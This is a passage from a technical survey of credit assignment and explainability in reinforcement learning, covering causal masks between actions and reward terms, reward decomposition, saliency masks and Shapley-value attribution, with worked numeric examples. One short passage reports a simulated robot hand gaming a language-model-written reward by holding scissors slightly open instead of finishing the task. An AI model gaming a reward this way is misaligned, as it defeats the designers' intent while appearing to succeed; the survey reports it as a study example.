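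The score measures how hard it is to replace a variable in a particular data set. It also depends on how much the variable varies. If the agent halved the spread of a1, the score would drop from 0.35 to 0.11, even with the same reward function. Quadrupling the variance of the reward noise would have the same effect. If a trained agent always chose the same a1 in the same state, the score would be 0, because the state would already determine a1. The score also has no sign, so it would still be 0.35 if a1 lowered the reward instead of raising it.

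### A matrix of action variables and reward terms

A robot that drives and reaches at the same time has many motors and several goals. Causal MoMa, the method in *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation*, applies the leave-one-out test to every pair of an action variable and a reward term. It therefore requires each reward term, such as the penalty for hitting something with the base, to be given separately.

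The robot first acts at random while the method records states, actions and reward terms. Random actions are interventions, so given enough data, a score above 0 reflects a real effect of the action.

One of the robots, Fetch, has 11 action variables and 8 reward terms. Training a separate predictor for each of the 88 pairs would take a lot of computation, so Causal MoMa trains only 8, one for each reward term. The predictors' design comes from *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which used it to predict the next state.

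Each predictor converts every action variable into its own feature vector of 128 numbers, and the whole state into another. It then takes the largest number in each position across all the vectors, and a second network predicts the reward term from the result. To hide a variable, the method replaces its vector with minus infinity in every position. An invented case with vectors of three numbers shows what happens:

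| Input | All variables visible | a2 hidden |
|---|---|---|
| State | (0.2, 1.5, −0.3) | (0.2, 1.5, −0.3) |
| a1 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) |
| a2 | (−1.0, 0.7, 0.8) | (−∞, −∞, −∞) |
| Element-wise maximum | (0.9, 1.5, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.5, 0.4) |

Zeros would not hide a2 reliably, because zero is greater than any negative number. Each training update improves two predictions, one from all the variables and one with a randomly chosen action variable hidden. The method computes the scores on data held out of training.

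A cell of the matrix becomes 1 if its score is above 0.02 and 0 otherwise. A variable with a linear effect and normally distributed values passes this threshold if it contributes at least 4% as much variance as the remaining noise. In the running example, the method would still detect a1 if its coefficient shrank from 1 to about 0.2.

Rare effects are easier to miss. Suppose an action variable has the same effect as a1, but only while the robot is holding something, which happens in 5% of the recorded steps. Its average score is 0.05·0.35 = 0.0175, so its cell stays empty.

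The researchers checked the matrix on a small grid world with five reward terms. The agent has two movement variables and two for a virtual arm, each with three possible values. It earns 1 for each move towards the goal, vertically or horizontally, and loses 1 for each move away. Stepping on an orange tile costs 5. So does leaving a green or blue tile without having made the right arm movement. The learned matrix, drawn as a heatmap, looks like this:

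| Action variable | Vertical progress | Horizontal progress | Orange tile | Green tile | Blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up/down | ■ | □ | ■ | □ | □ |
| Left/right | □ | ■ | ■ | □ | □ |
| Arm 1 | □ | □ | □ | ■ | □ |
| Arm 2 | □ | □ | □ | □ | ■ |

This matrix agrees in all 20 cells with the one the researchers derived from the reward rules. However, their matrix may omit some weak effects. The green and blue penalties apply when the agent leaves the tile, so if one of the three values of a movement variable means standing still, movement also affects these penalties. This effect would arise only on those tiles and after a wrong arm movement, and an average score can miss such a rare effect.

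### How the policy gradient uses the matrix

Policy gradient methods make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, as measured by its advantage. Normally, every action variable receives the same advantage, calculated from the total reward. Causal MoMa calculates one advantage for each reward term, and each action variable receives the sum of those in its row of the matrix.

Suppose that at one step the advantages are +1 for vertical progress, −1 for horizontal progress, −5 for the green tile and 0 for the rest. The total is −5, so an ordinary method would discourage all four parts of the action, including the useful vertical move. With the matrix, up/down receives +1, left/right receives −1, arm 1 receives −5 and arm 2 receives 0.

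In the grid world, the standard algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) never reached the goal. It learned to avoid all coloured tiles because its arm movements were usually wrong early in training, and the penalties discouraged it from walking onto the tiles. Causal MoMa reached the goal. A matrix drawn by hand, which linked both movement variables to both kinds of progress and both arm variables to both arm penalties, worked almost as well, even though four of its entries were unnecessary. With a random matrix, training failed completely.

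The researchers prove that the update is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the matrix is correct. But an advantage also includes future rewards, and the grid-world matrix records only effects within a single step. It therefore has no entry for the penalty that moving onto a green tile exposes the agent to one step later. This omission helped here because the arm could learn to prevent the penalty. If no arm movement could prevent it, the agent would still have no reason to walk around the tile.

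The method can detect delayed effects by testing actions over k steps against the sum of the rewards in those steps. One experiment used a version of the grid world that gives a reward only at the end. With k = 1, the method detected the link when the reward depended on an arm movement at the last step, but missed it when the movement came at the first step. It detected the effect of the first-step movement with k = 5. The user therefore needs some idea of the delay in advance to choose k.

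The larger tests used Fetch and a second robot, HSR, in simulated homes. Each robot had to reach a point with its hand while avoiding collisions, keeping the hand at a set angle, and looking at the goal. The table gives success rates over 1,000 trials.

| Training method | HSR | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Causal MoMa | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| PPO with the total reward | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| Separation of arm and base by hand | 76.1% | 78.7% |

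On a real HSR, the policy trained in simulation came within 15 cm of the target without a collision in 50 of 54 runs. A motion planner that received a map of the room and replanned every three seconds did so in 23. The planner did better only with a fixed target and fixed obstacles, where the robot running the learned policy got trapped by a sofa bed.

Like GRD's returns, this success is only weak evidence that every matrix entry is right, since the grid-world agent did nearly as well with four wrong entries. The researchers had no true matrix for Fetch or HSR, so they judged the learned matrices to be close by inspecting them and by the improvement in training.

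Later methods have changed what the rows stand for. *SLAC* (2025) first learns new action variables in simulation, each of which controls one thing, such as the robot's base position. It then uses a dependency matrix to remove irrelevant action variables from each reward term's value estimate. This matrix should have fewer filled cells, but a reader has to find out what each learned variable does.

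Other researchers still assign rewards by hand. *HOTICE* (2026) trains a humanoid robot with 8 arm joints and 12 leg joints by dividing the reward terms into arm, leg and shared sets. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026) gives each action variable a target quantity and updates the variable using only the change in that quantity. This approximates the true gradient as long as each action variable has little effect on the other variables' target quantities. A leave-one-out matrix could test that condition.

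### The same test for state variables

*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the test to state variables. Its causal reward model predicts the reward from the state and action. The method hides one state variable at a time and marks it as a parent of the reward if the score reaches a threshold. A separate model learns how state variables influence one another. The agent keeps the reward's parents and every variable that influences them, directly or indirectly, so a chain such as battery charge to motor speed to forward speed stays complete.

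Wang and colleagues test the method on irrelevant variables that change, a test that Ant's contact forces did not provide. They add 40 such variables, of which 20 are random combinations of the action variables and 20 are random numbers. In a task where a robot arm stacks one block on another, the method excludes these variables, as well as two other blocks that the robot could move but doesn't need. The agent also maintains its success rate when noise replaces all the irrelevant variables.

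The paper also reports that the method classified 95.7% of state variables correctly for lifting and for stacking, and 98.8% for a task with a tool. These figures are not evidence about the reward model, because Wang and colleagues supplied the true parents of the reward for that comparison so that they could test the other model alone.

The stacking reward also shows that a score can depend on what the agent has learned to do. The position of the lower block affects the reward only once the robot has lifted the upper one. Until then, hiding that position doesn't make the predictor less accurate, so a heatmap would show the lower block as irrelevant to the task. Wang and colleagues expect the agent to discover such links as it improves. When the set of relevant variables changes, their method resets the policy and retrains it on the stored data.

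Redundant sensors are a harder problem, because more practice doesn't remove the redundancy. If the noise variance of s2 fell from 0.25 to 0.004, the score of s1 would fall to 0.018. With a threshold of 0.02, the test would then reject both sensors, just as it would if s2 were an exact copy of s1. In the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues assume that no state variables are redundant. Their example of redundancy is a robot state that includes both the joint angles of an arm and the position of its hand, which is common in practice.

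### Counting changes when the action is yes or no

Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, uses a test that needs no neural network. It works for actions with two options and asks whether a state variable changes more often under one option than the other:

`z = |rate_yes - rate_no| / sqrt(p*(1 - p)*(1/n_yes + 1/n_no))`

The rates are the shares of steps on which the variable changed, p is that share over all steps, and n is the number of steps with each action. A variable that changes on more than 90% of steps under both actions is a "clock", and one that never changes is "static". Of the rest, those with z above 4 are "controlled" and the others are "noise".

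In Selvakumar's test task, an agent decides at the first step whether to repair a watch and learns 50 steps later whether this paid off. The state consists of a repaired flag, two counters for wear during transport, the brand and the time. Later actions have no effect, and the agent chooses them at random. The first classification comes after 2,000 steps, or about 40 episodes. If the agent repaired the watch in 20 of them, the flag changed on 2% of the roughly 1,000 "yes" steps and on none of the "no" steps, which gives z = 4.5. A counter that changed on 11% of the "yes" steps and 9% of the "no" steps would also differ by two percentage points, but its z would be only 1.5, because the number of changes varies more by chance when changes are more common.

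The labels were correct in all 20 runs: one controlled variable, two noise variables, one static variable and one clock. The agent needed 1,532 episodes on average to make the right first decision 95% of the time, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER.

However, a variable labelled "noise" here can still affect the reward. The label means only that the action doesn't affect how often the variable changes. The two counters together reduce the reward for an average repaired watch by about 18, while resale prices range from 18 to 59, so a causal mask for the reward would include both counters. Because the labels describe what the agent controls, a heatmap of them would show something different from the matrix above.

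The test also ignores the direction and size of a change. If one action pushes a cart left and the other pushes it right, the cart's position changes at every step under both, so the test labels the position a clock. For a language-model agent that reads free text, Selvakumar replaces the test with a fixed rule, because free text has no separate state variables to count.

### Separating an app's effect from a person's habits

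Someone who walks 3,000 steps after receiving a suggestion to be active might have walked most of them anyway. The activity system in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* divides a weekly survey score for how the person feels about being active among twelve decisions. To do this, it must first distinguish the steps a suggestion caused from those the person would have walked without it.

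The system fits a regression to the step count in the four hours after each decision. One part of the regression covers circumstances such as recent activity, the day and the person's current attitude to exercise. The other covers the suggestion, with separate effects for morning and afternoon. If the regression predicted 2,700 steps without the suggestion and 3,000 with it, the suggestion would get credit for 300 steps. This again compares predictions with and without the action, but the result has a sign and a unit that people understand. The separation is possible because the decisions are partly random. The system sends suggestions with a probability of 0.5 in the first week and keeps the probability between 0.1 and 0.9 afterwards.

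Some measurements, such as how people expect their next activity to feel, are taken only once a day, after two decisions. A similar regression estimates how much each suggestion contributed and splits the remainder evenly. A second regression then uses these estimates and the person's state to calculate twelve shares, fitted so that their sum is as close as possible to the weekly outcome. Because the state is included, a decision's share also reflects the circumstances in which the system made it.

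The researchers tested the system on simulated people modelled on 28 participants in an earlier trial. Across 200 simulated trials of 36 weeks, only the version that divided the weekly outcome did better than sending suggestions at random. It learned to send more suggestions in the morning. The gain was small when suggestions had a weak or moderate effect, and clear only when the researchers strengthened the effect that suggestions had, through step counts, on how people felt.

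## Splitting the reward into named parts and the state into matching factors

Causal MoMa requires each reward term separately, but an agent usually receives only the total. Reward decomposition keeps the terms separate during training so they can explain the agent's choices. Earlier researchers had split rewards to speed up learning, but Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues made explanation the main purpose in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019).

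### Comparing two actions term by term

Their agent learns action values. Q(s, a) is the return it expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. With decomposition, it learns one action value for each reward term, and these add up to the total:

`Q(s, a) = Q_crash(s, a) + Q_fuel(s, a) + Q_speed(s, a) + ...`

To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, we subtract the two actions' values term by term and draw one bar for each difference. An invented example for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down gently, compares firing the main engine with doing nothing:

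| Reward term | Advantage of firing the engine |
|---|---|
| Speed | +6 |
| Crash | +5 |
| Distance to landing pad | +2 |
| Safe landing | +1 |
| Main-engine fuel | −4 |
| Tilt | −3 |
| Leg contact | −0.5 |

Seven bars are readable, but some reward functions have many more terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the critical reasons on each side.

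The disadvantages here add up to 7.5. The critical advantages are the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds that. Speed alone is not enough, but speed and crash together give 11. The critical disadvantages show why both are needed. They are the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds what is left after removing the smaller of the two advantages. Here 6 is left, and fuel and tilt together give 7. So the agent fires the engine because a lower speed and a lower risk of crashing together outweigh all the drawbacks, and neither alone would outweigh fuel and tilt. If an action has no disadvantages, both sets are empty.

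The explanation makes sense only if all the values describe the same future behaviour. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), doesn't meet this condition because each term's value assumes that the agent will later do whatever is best for that term alone. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, whereas the estimated value of staying included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, although the agent never went for either. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every term's value using the next action with the highest total value. They prove that the values then converge to the correct ones when the problem is small enough to store them in a table.

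In Lunar Lander, the explanations showed that shaping terms, extra rewards meant to guide learning, determined almost all of the agent's decisions. Near the landing pad, where the crash penalty should have mattered most, the critical reasons were speed and distance. The separate values also showed a training error, since some terms that can only be penalties had large positive values. The researchers traced this error to the optimiser.

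*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later works that combine these comparisons with other kinds of explanation. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), the designer doesn't have to separate the terms by hand, because a language model reads the reward function's code and rewrites it to return a list of named parts.

### How much each term affects a decision

A term can have a large value without affecting the agent's choice. If a robot will stay upright whatever it does next, the bonus for staying upright adds the same amount to every action's value. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) measures a term's influence by how much the agent's decision would change without it.

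Ideally, we would remove the term, find the best policy for the remaining reward, and measure how far the chosen action moves. Because this takes too much computation, MacGlashan and colleagues compare slopes at the agent's current action:

`influence_i = length of (slope of Q - slope of Q without term i)`

The slope shows how the expected return changes with each action variable. Each influence is usually divided by the sum of all the influences, so that the shares add up to 1.

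Since Q is a sum, the expression in brackets is the slope of term i's own value, multiplied by the term's weight. This makes the metric easy to compute, but it can differ sharply from the ideal definition. For example, if there is one action variable and two terms with the values −a² and −9(a − 1)², the best action is 0.9. Removing the first term would move the best action to 1, while removing the second would move it to 0, which is nine times as far. Yet the slopes at 0.9 are −1.8 and +1.8, so the metric gives the terms equal influence. With two terms, the metric always gives equal influence at the best action, unless that action is at the limit of its range.

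The metric was still useful for finding problems in training. In a version of Bipedal Walker (a simulated two-legged robot) with added obstacles, the penalty for falling dominated early decisions, and the agent, which had learned to stand still, expected almost no reward for moving forward. When MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, the robot made more progress early on. In Lunar Lander, the shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, which agrees with the earlier finding.

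The researchers also found a problem with the state in Lunar Lander. After touchdown, the simulator waits many steps before paying the landing reward. The agent's prediction of this reward stayed flat during the wait because none of its state variables changed. Adding a variable for the time since the lander stopped moving improved the prediction. The researchers could see from the separate values which term the agent predicted badly, but they had to work out for themselves which part of the state was missing.

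### Learning the parts and their states together

In *RD2* (2020), Lin, Yang and colleagues try to learn both the parts of the reward and the part of the state that each depends on, using only the total reward. Their test case is a grid where the agent gains 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. The state consists of the coordinates of the agent, the treasure and the monster.

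Many useless splits add up exactly to the total reward, so matching the total isn't enough. In the table, r is the total reward and f is any function of the agent's position.

| Split of the reward | State needed for each part |
|---|---|
| r/2 and r/2 | Everything; everything |
| r and 0 | Everything; nothing |
| r + f and −f | Everything; the agent's position |
| Treasure reward and monster reward | Agent and treasure; agent and monster |

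Only in the last row does each part need something that the other doesn't. RD2 looks for splits like this with three losses:

`L_sum = (r - (r̂1 + r̂2 + ...))^2`

`L_compact = sum over i of log(total of mask_i)`

`L_diverse = -(sum over pairs of log(total of positive part of (mask_i - mask_j)))`

The first loss makes the predicted parts add up to the reward. The second favours small masks, which discourages giving both parts the whole state. The third favours masks that each keep something the other removes. It becomes infinite if one mask lies entirely inside the other, which rules out splitting the reward into r and 0.

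In the treasure task, the masks settled on the correct coordinates. RD2 could also distinguish two situations with a total reward of 0. It predicted reward parts of 0.11 and −0.15 when nothing happened, and 1.92 and −1.84 when the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster at the same step.

A fixed mask would be useless for games played from images because the objects move. So RD2 applies its masks to the features that a neural network extracts from the image, and computes a new mask for every state. A cell in the resulting heatmap describes what the reward predictor uses in one frame, whereas a causal mask describes the reward function for the whole task.

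### The demands in Causal State Distillation

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, place similar demands on the masks and use them to explain an agent's actions. Their method R-Mask learns reward parts from the total reward. Each part has its own mask and its own reward network. The demands are:

- **Sufficiency:** the masked states must contain enough information to predict the reward. The loss is the difference between the real reward and the sum of the predicted parts. Without it, the masks could remove everything.
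- **Sparseness:** each masked state should reveal as little as possible about the full state. In practice, the method penalises the total of each mask and its logarithm. Without this penalty, a mask could keep the whole image.
- **Orthogonality:** the masked states should share little information. The method minimises the estimated mutual information between each pair. Without this demand, all the masks could highlight the same objects.

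A further objective makes the extracted features insensitive to irrelevant parts of the image, such as the displayed score, which researchers must identify in advance. The method blends some visual statistics of a frame with those of a frame without the score, and trains the network to produce nearly the same features as it did before the blending.

Orthogonality is weaker than RD2's diversity loss, which requires each mask to keep some information of its own. An empty mask satisfies orthogonality because it shares no information with any other mask, and it is also perfectly sparse. The useless split into r and 0 can therefore meet all three demands. Lu and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest an extra objective that ties each masked state to its own part of the reward, but their published pseudocode for R-Mask doesn't include it.

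Orthogonality can also push too far. In the treasure task, both masks need the agent's coordinates, so the correct masks must overlap.

### The Gopher heatmaps and what they cost

In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a gopher. In Lu and colleagues' version, hitting the gopher earns 0.8 and filling a hole earns 0.15. R-Mask learned one mask that covers the farmer and the gopher, and another that covers the ground. In a frame where the agent earned both rewards, it predicted parts of 0.827 and 0.199.

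For comparison, the researchers trained an agent that also predicts two reward parts from the total, but from the full image and without the demands. Its heatmap for a frame in which the agent filled a hole highlights a flying bird or has no clear focus. The comparison changes both the agent and the heatmap method, so the difference may come partly from the method. R-Mask's heatmaps show its learned masks, while the other agent has no masks, so its heatmaps come from GradCAM, a separate technique that uses a network's gradients to find important image regions.

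R-Mask Lite is a fairer comparison because it has masks but lacks the sparseness and orthogonality objectives. Lu and colleagues also test Q-Mask and a Lite version of it. Q-Mask receives the true reward parts and gives the agent only the masked states to act on. They measure fidelity, the share of decisions that stay the same when the agent sees the masked states instead of the full one. Fidelity doesn't apply to Q-Mask because its agent never sees the full state.

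| Game | Method | Fidelity | Share of state kept | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | R-Mask | 84.6% | 0.106 | 14.5 |
| Gopher | R-Mask Lite | 79.9% | 0.488 | 12.5 |
| Gopher | Q-Mask | – | 0.782 | 13.6 |
| Gopher | Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.468 | 12.2 |
| MsPacman | R-Mask | 65.8% | 0.435 | 27.9 |
| MsPacman | R-Mask Lite | 88.2% | 0.932 | 29.7 |
| MsPacman | Q-Mask | – | 0.0003 | 19.8 |
| MsPacman | Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.826 | 29.9 |

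In Gopher, the demands made R-Mask's masks much smaller, and fidelity and return both rose. MsPacman, where the agent earns rewards for dots, energy pills and ghosts, was harder. R-Mask's masks became smaller there too, but about a third of the agent's decisions changed when it saw only the masked states. Q-Mask removed almost everything, and its return was a third lower than its Lite version's.

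The paper also reports orthogonality scores, but they are hard to use. A table marks higher scores as better, while the text describes lower scores as better. For masks of zeros and ones, the formula in the appendix gives the area that either mask covers, not the area they share. Some of the printed scores are negative, which is impossible for an area.

It's unclear whether R-Mask performs worse than ordinary reward decomposition. The text describes its return in Gopher as slightly lower, but a table of scores after ten million steps lists 8,671 for R-Mask and 7,881 for ordinary decomposition, with a warning that the comparison is rough. An agent that learned to predict known reward parts as an extra task had a more definite drop in performance, of 7.6%.

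In R-Mask, the agent chooses its actions from the full image, so the masks show what the reward predictor uses, not necessarily what the agent uses. Lu and colleagues often interpret the masks as the agent's attention, but a fidelity of 66% in MsPacman is a reason to doubt that interpretation, at least in that game.

The treasure task is the only one where Lu and colleagues could compare masks with known answers. Q-Mask, which had the advantage of knowing the true reward parts, came close to the correct masks, with an average error score of 0.51 over ten runs. Although R-Mask produced the clearest Gopher heatmaps, it scored 1.91 on the treasure task, and the researchers count only scores below 1 as good. It predicted the total reward well but often left the monster's coordinates in the treasure mask.

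Q-Mask's agent sees nothing else, so it also loses any useful information that a mask wrongly removes. *Masked IRL* (2025), which learns a reward function from demonstrations, uses a gentler mask. It keeps every state variable, adds random noise to those marked irrelevant, and penalises the reward model if its output changes. A wrongly marked variable can then still contribute if the demonstrations give enough evidence for it.

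### Masks that leave the reward unchanged

A mask can also explain an agent that has already finished training. Many methods look for the smallest part of the image that makes the agent choose the same action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is too strict, because steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid an oncoming car equally well. Their mask only has to preserve the reward:

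`objective = -(normal reward - reward when acting on the masked image)^2 - α*(total of mask)`

The weight α sets how strongly the method favours small masks. The simulator's reward function provides no gradients, so the researchers train the mask network by reinforcement learning, with single-step episodes.

They tested it in Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent should stay on the right side of its lane. Masks that preserved the action highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line. The mask that preserved the reward usually highlighted only the right white line. When the researchers erased the yellow line, the agent drove about as well as before. Erasing the left line made its driving slightly worse, and erasing the right line made it much worse.

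They also trained a new agent on roads without a yellow line. The action-based method still highlighted the yellow line for this agent, which they take as proof that the highlight is wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because a network can respond to something it never saw in training, as the Ant policies did when noise appeared in unused inputs. The yellow line might therefore affect the agent's exact steering angle without affecting its reward.

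This kind of mask shows what the agent needs to see, which can be completely different from what a causal mask shows, namely the variables that enter the reward function. For example, Duckietown's lane reward depends on the car's position, and the white line is only evidence of it. In the running example, an agent without access to s1 might rely on s2, and a reward-preserving mask would then highlight s2 even though it never enters the reward.

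The one-step objective is also weak in games that rarely give a reward. On most steps, the agent receives a reward of 0 whatever it does, so even a blank mask preserves the reward. Yang and colleagues propose a version that compares rewards over several steps. With ten steps in Duckietown, the mask still highlighted the white lines, but further ahead on the road.

### When a learned part deserves a name

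In GRD, many reward sequences could give the same return, so the method needed a way to select one. Learned reward parts have the same ambiguity within a single step, because different parts can add up to the same reward even when the masks are correct. In the treasure task, for example, we can add any function of the agent's position to the treasure part and subtract it from the monster part. The total reward doesn't change, and neither does the state each part needs, because both parts already depend on the agent's position.

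Lu and colleagues' results contain an example. They print R-Mask's predictions for a state with the treasure on the agent's right and the monster on its left:

| Quantity | Right | Down | Left | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True treasure part | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned treasure part | 2.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| True monster part | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Learned monster part | −0.29 | −0.26 | −2.19 | −0.30 |
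| Learned total | 2.00 | 0.02 | −1.90 | 0.02 |

The total is nearly right for every action, but about 0.28 has moved from the monster part to the treasure part. This shift looks harmless in a heatmap of single-step rewards, but it matters more when we compare expected returns. Without discounting, an action that makes the episode ten steps longer would gain 2.8 in the treasure part and lose 2.8 in the monster part. A term-by-term comparison would then show two spurious reasons, one for the action and one against it, each larger than the reward for the treasure.

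We could remove a constant shift by requiring every part to be 0 when nothing happens. If the shift depends on the agent's position, each position would need its own case in which nothing happens.

The events must also occur separately in the data. In MsPacman, the agent can eat ghosts only after swallowing an energy pill, and Lu and colleagues found that the masks for ghosts and pills often looked alike. RD2 made some errors even with events that do occur separately. In two frames where the agent received a reward of 0.8 for catching a gopher, RD2 assigned only about 0.6 to the gopher part and more than 0.2 to the ground part.

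The algorithms output numbered parts, and people name them after looking at the results. Lu and colleagues checked by hand which part belonged to the gopher. For the game UpNDown, Lin and colleagues link the first part to cars in one passage and to flags in another. The order is arbitrary, so this inconsistency doesn't affect the method, but it shows that the label "flag reward" is an interpretation. The label would be better supported if the part rose when the agent hit a flag, stayed near 0 otherwise, and reappeared when training was repeated from a different random start.

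### Changing the weights of named terms

Terms written by a designer avoid this ambiguity, since their formulas are known. They also allow a direct experiment, which is to change a term's weight and watch what the agent does. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, do this with Coup, a card game in which players may claim to hold cards that they don't have. The agent learns separate values for winning, successful challenges, successful lies, and baiting an opponent into a mistaken challenge. It chooses the action with the highest weighted sum:

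`score(a) = m_win*Q_win(a) + m_challenge*Q_challenge(a) + m_lie*Q_lie(a) + m_bait*Q_bait(a)`

During training, the weight for winning was 1 and the other weights were 0. The researchers then varied the lie weight from −5 to 5 without further training. With a lie weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies and it won less often. With negative lie weights, it almost stopped lying and won nearly as often as before. So the lie value captured something that controls the agent's behaviour, which a heatmap alone couldn't have shown.

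The lie term covers less than its name suggests. It is 1 when a lie succeeds and 0 when it fails, so its value is the expected number of future successful lies, with later ones counting for less. A negative weight can therefore discourage an honest action that would create chances to lie later, while barely discouraging a lie that is likely to fail. The values also describe the agent's behaviour under the training weights. Once the weights change, the agent behaves differently and the predictions may no longer hold. MacGlashan and colleagues had already pointed out this limitation.

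A sensible name doesn't guarantee that a reward term is useful. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that should open a pair of scissors. A language model wrote a reward function with a term for how far the scissors were open. The robot held them slightly open and collected this reward without completing the task.

Their method, CRWM, looks for reward terms that contribute to success. It trains many policies with different weights on these terms and records how well each performs the task. Because the researchers set the weights, these are interventions on the reward function. A causal model turns the results into a first graph of the terms, and CRWM refines this graph with step-by-step records of positions, speeds and contact forces. A language model then receives the graph as text and gives a coefficient of 0 to terms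 marked as misleading.

The researchers built the graph from 14 tasks with a robot hand and tested it on six others. On two of the harder ones, the resulting agents succeeded 92% of the time (throwing and catching) and 87% of the time (lifting a pot). This matched a method that needed one to four rounds of trial and revision across the six tasks. CRWM needed none, although the language model still wrote 16 candidate reward functions for each task.

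An edge in this graph means something different from an entry in a causal mask. The reward function included the openness of the scissors, so a correct mask would mark it with a 1. CRWM would remove it because rewarding it did not help the robot do the task.

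## Sharing a reward among variables with Shapley values

Several variables may contribute to a reward term at a given step, even when the term has a clear name. A causal mask only lists those variables, and a leave-one-out score is an average over many steps. Shapley values divide a single number, such as the reward at one step, into one share for each variable. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation fairly among the players of a game.

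### The formula and its axioms

Let v(K) be the result that a set K of players achieves without the others. The share of player i is

`share(i) = sum over sets K without i of [|K|! * (n - |K| - 1)! / n!] * (v(K and i) - v(K))`

Here n is the number of players, |K| is the number of players in K, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3·2·1). The fraction in square brackets is the probability that exactly the members of K arrive before i if the players arrive in random order. Player i's share is therefore the average change in the result when i arrives.

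Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties have a majority, so if the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always turns a failed vote into a successful one. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so all three get a share of 1/3, although one has only 2 seats.

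When we attribute a reward, the players are the variables, and v(K) is the reward we would expect if we knew only the variables in K. Shapley values are the only way of dividing the reward that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the result with all variables known and the result with none known.
- Linearity: if the result is a weighted sum of several results, each share is the same weighted sum of the separate shares.
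- Symmetry: two variables get equal shares if adding either one to any set of the others changes the result equally.
- Nullity: a variable that never changes the result gets 0.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Giving every variable the same share satisfies those three, even if one of the variables has no effect. The mistake doesn't affect their results because they require all four axioms.

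Linearity is useful when the reward has named terms, since we can divide each term separately and add up the shares.

The axioms determine the shares only once we have chosen v. In a parliament, it is obvious what happens when a party is absent, but a reward function needs a value for every input. We therefore have to decide what it should return when we don't know one of those values.

### Two ways of not knowing a variable

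The marginal approach averages the reward over the overall distribution of the unknown variables, while the conditional approach averages it over their distribution given the values of the known variables.

In the running example, suppose s1 and s2 are both 2. If we leave out the actions and the noise, the reward is 3·s1 = 6. The two approaches differ only when s2 is known and s1 is not. The marginal approach then uses the overall average of s1, which is 0, regardless of s2, so the expected reward is 0. The conditional approach estimates s1 from s2. Since s2 has a variance of 1.25, of which s1 contributes 1, the best estimate of s1 is 2/1.25 = 1.6, and the expected reward is 3·1.6 = 4.8.

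| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected reward, only s1 known | 6 | 6 |
| Expected reward, only s2 known | 0 | 4.8 |
| Expected reward, both known | 6 | 6 |
| **Share of s1** | **6** | **3.6** |
| **Share of s2** | **0** | **2.4** |

The conditional shares are averages over the two orders. If s1 comes first, it adds 6 and s2 adds nothing. If s2 comes first, it adds 4.8 and s1 adds the remaining 1.2. So s1 gets (6 + 1.2)/2 = 3.6, and s2 gets (4.8 + 0)/2 = 2.4.

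The marginal shares show which inputs the reward function used to produce these 6 points. The conditional shares measure how much an observer learned about the reward from each reading, so they are more useful for deciding which sensors to watch.

A misleading reading can even get a negative conditional share. If s1 is 2 but s2 is −1, the reward is still 6, and the shares are 7.2 for s1 and −1.2 for s2.

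Conditional shares also avoid the leave-one-out test's problem with redundant sensors. If s2 were an exact copy of s1, each would get a share of 3 instead of a score of 0.

Another reason Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach is that neural networks tend to use every input to some extent, so a marginal share of exactly 0 would rarely occur anyway. They also mention a variant that uses known causal relations. It counts only the orders in which a cause comes before its effects, so s1 always precedes s2 and gets all 6 points, even with conditional averages. But this variant requires the causal graph, which is often what the analyst is trying to find.

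### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a framework called SVERL, and the same researchers extended it in 2025. In its extended form, SVERL has three kinds of attribution, which use the same Shapley formula but define v(K) differently for a given state s:

- For behaviour, v(K) is the probability that the agent takes a particular action, averaged over the visited states that match s in the known variables.
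- For the outcome, v(K) is the expected return if the agent uses these averaged probabilities whenever it is in s, and acts on full information in all other states.
- For predictions, v(K) is the estimated value, averaged over the same matching states.

The averages give more weight to states the agent visits more often. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only the known variables, the averaged policy is closest to the original in squared error. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, they replace the probability with the average action, but they don't test this version.

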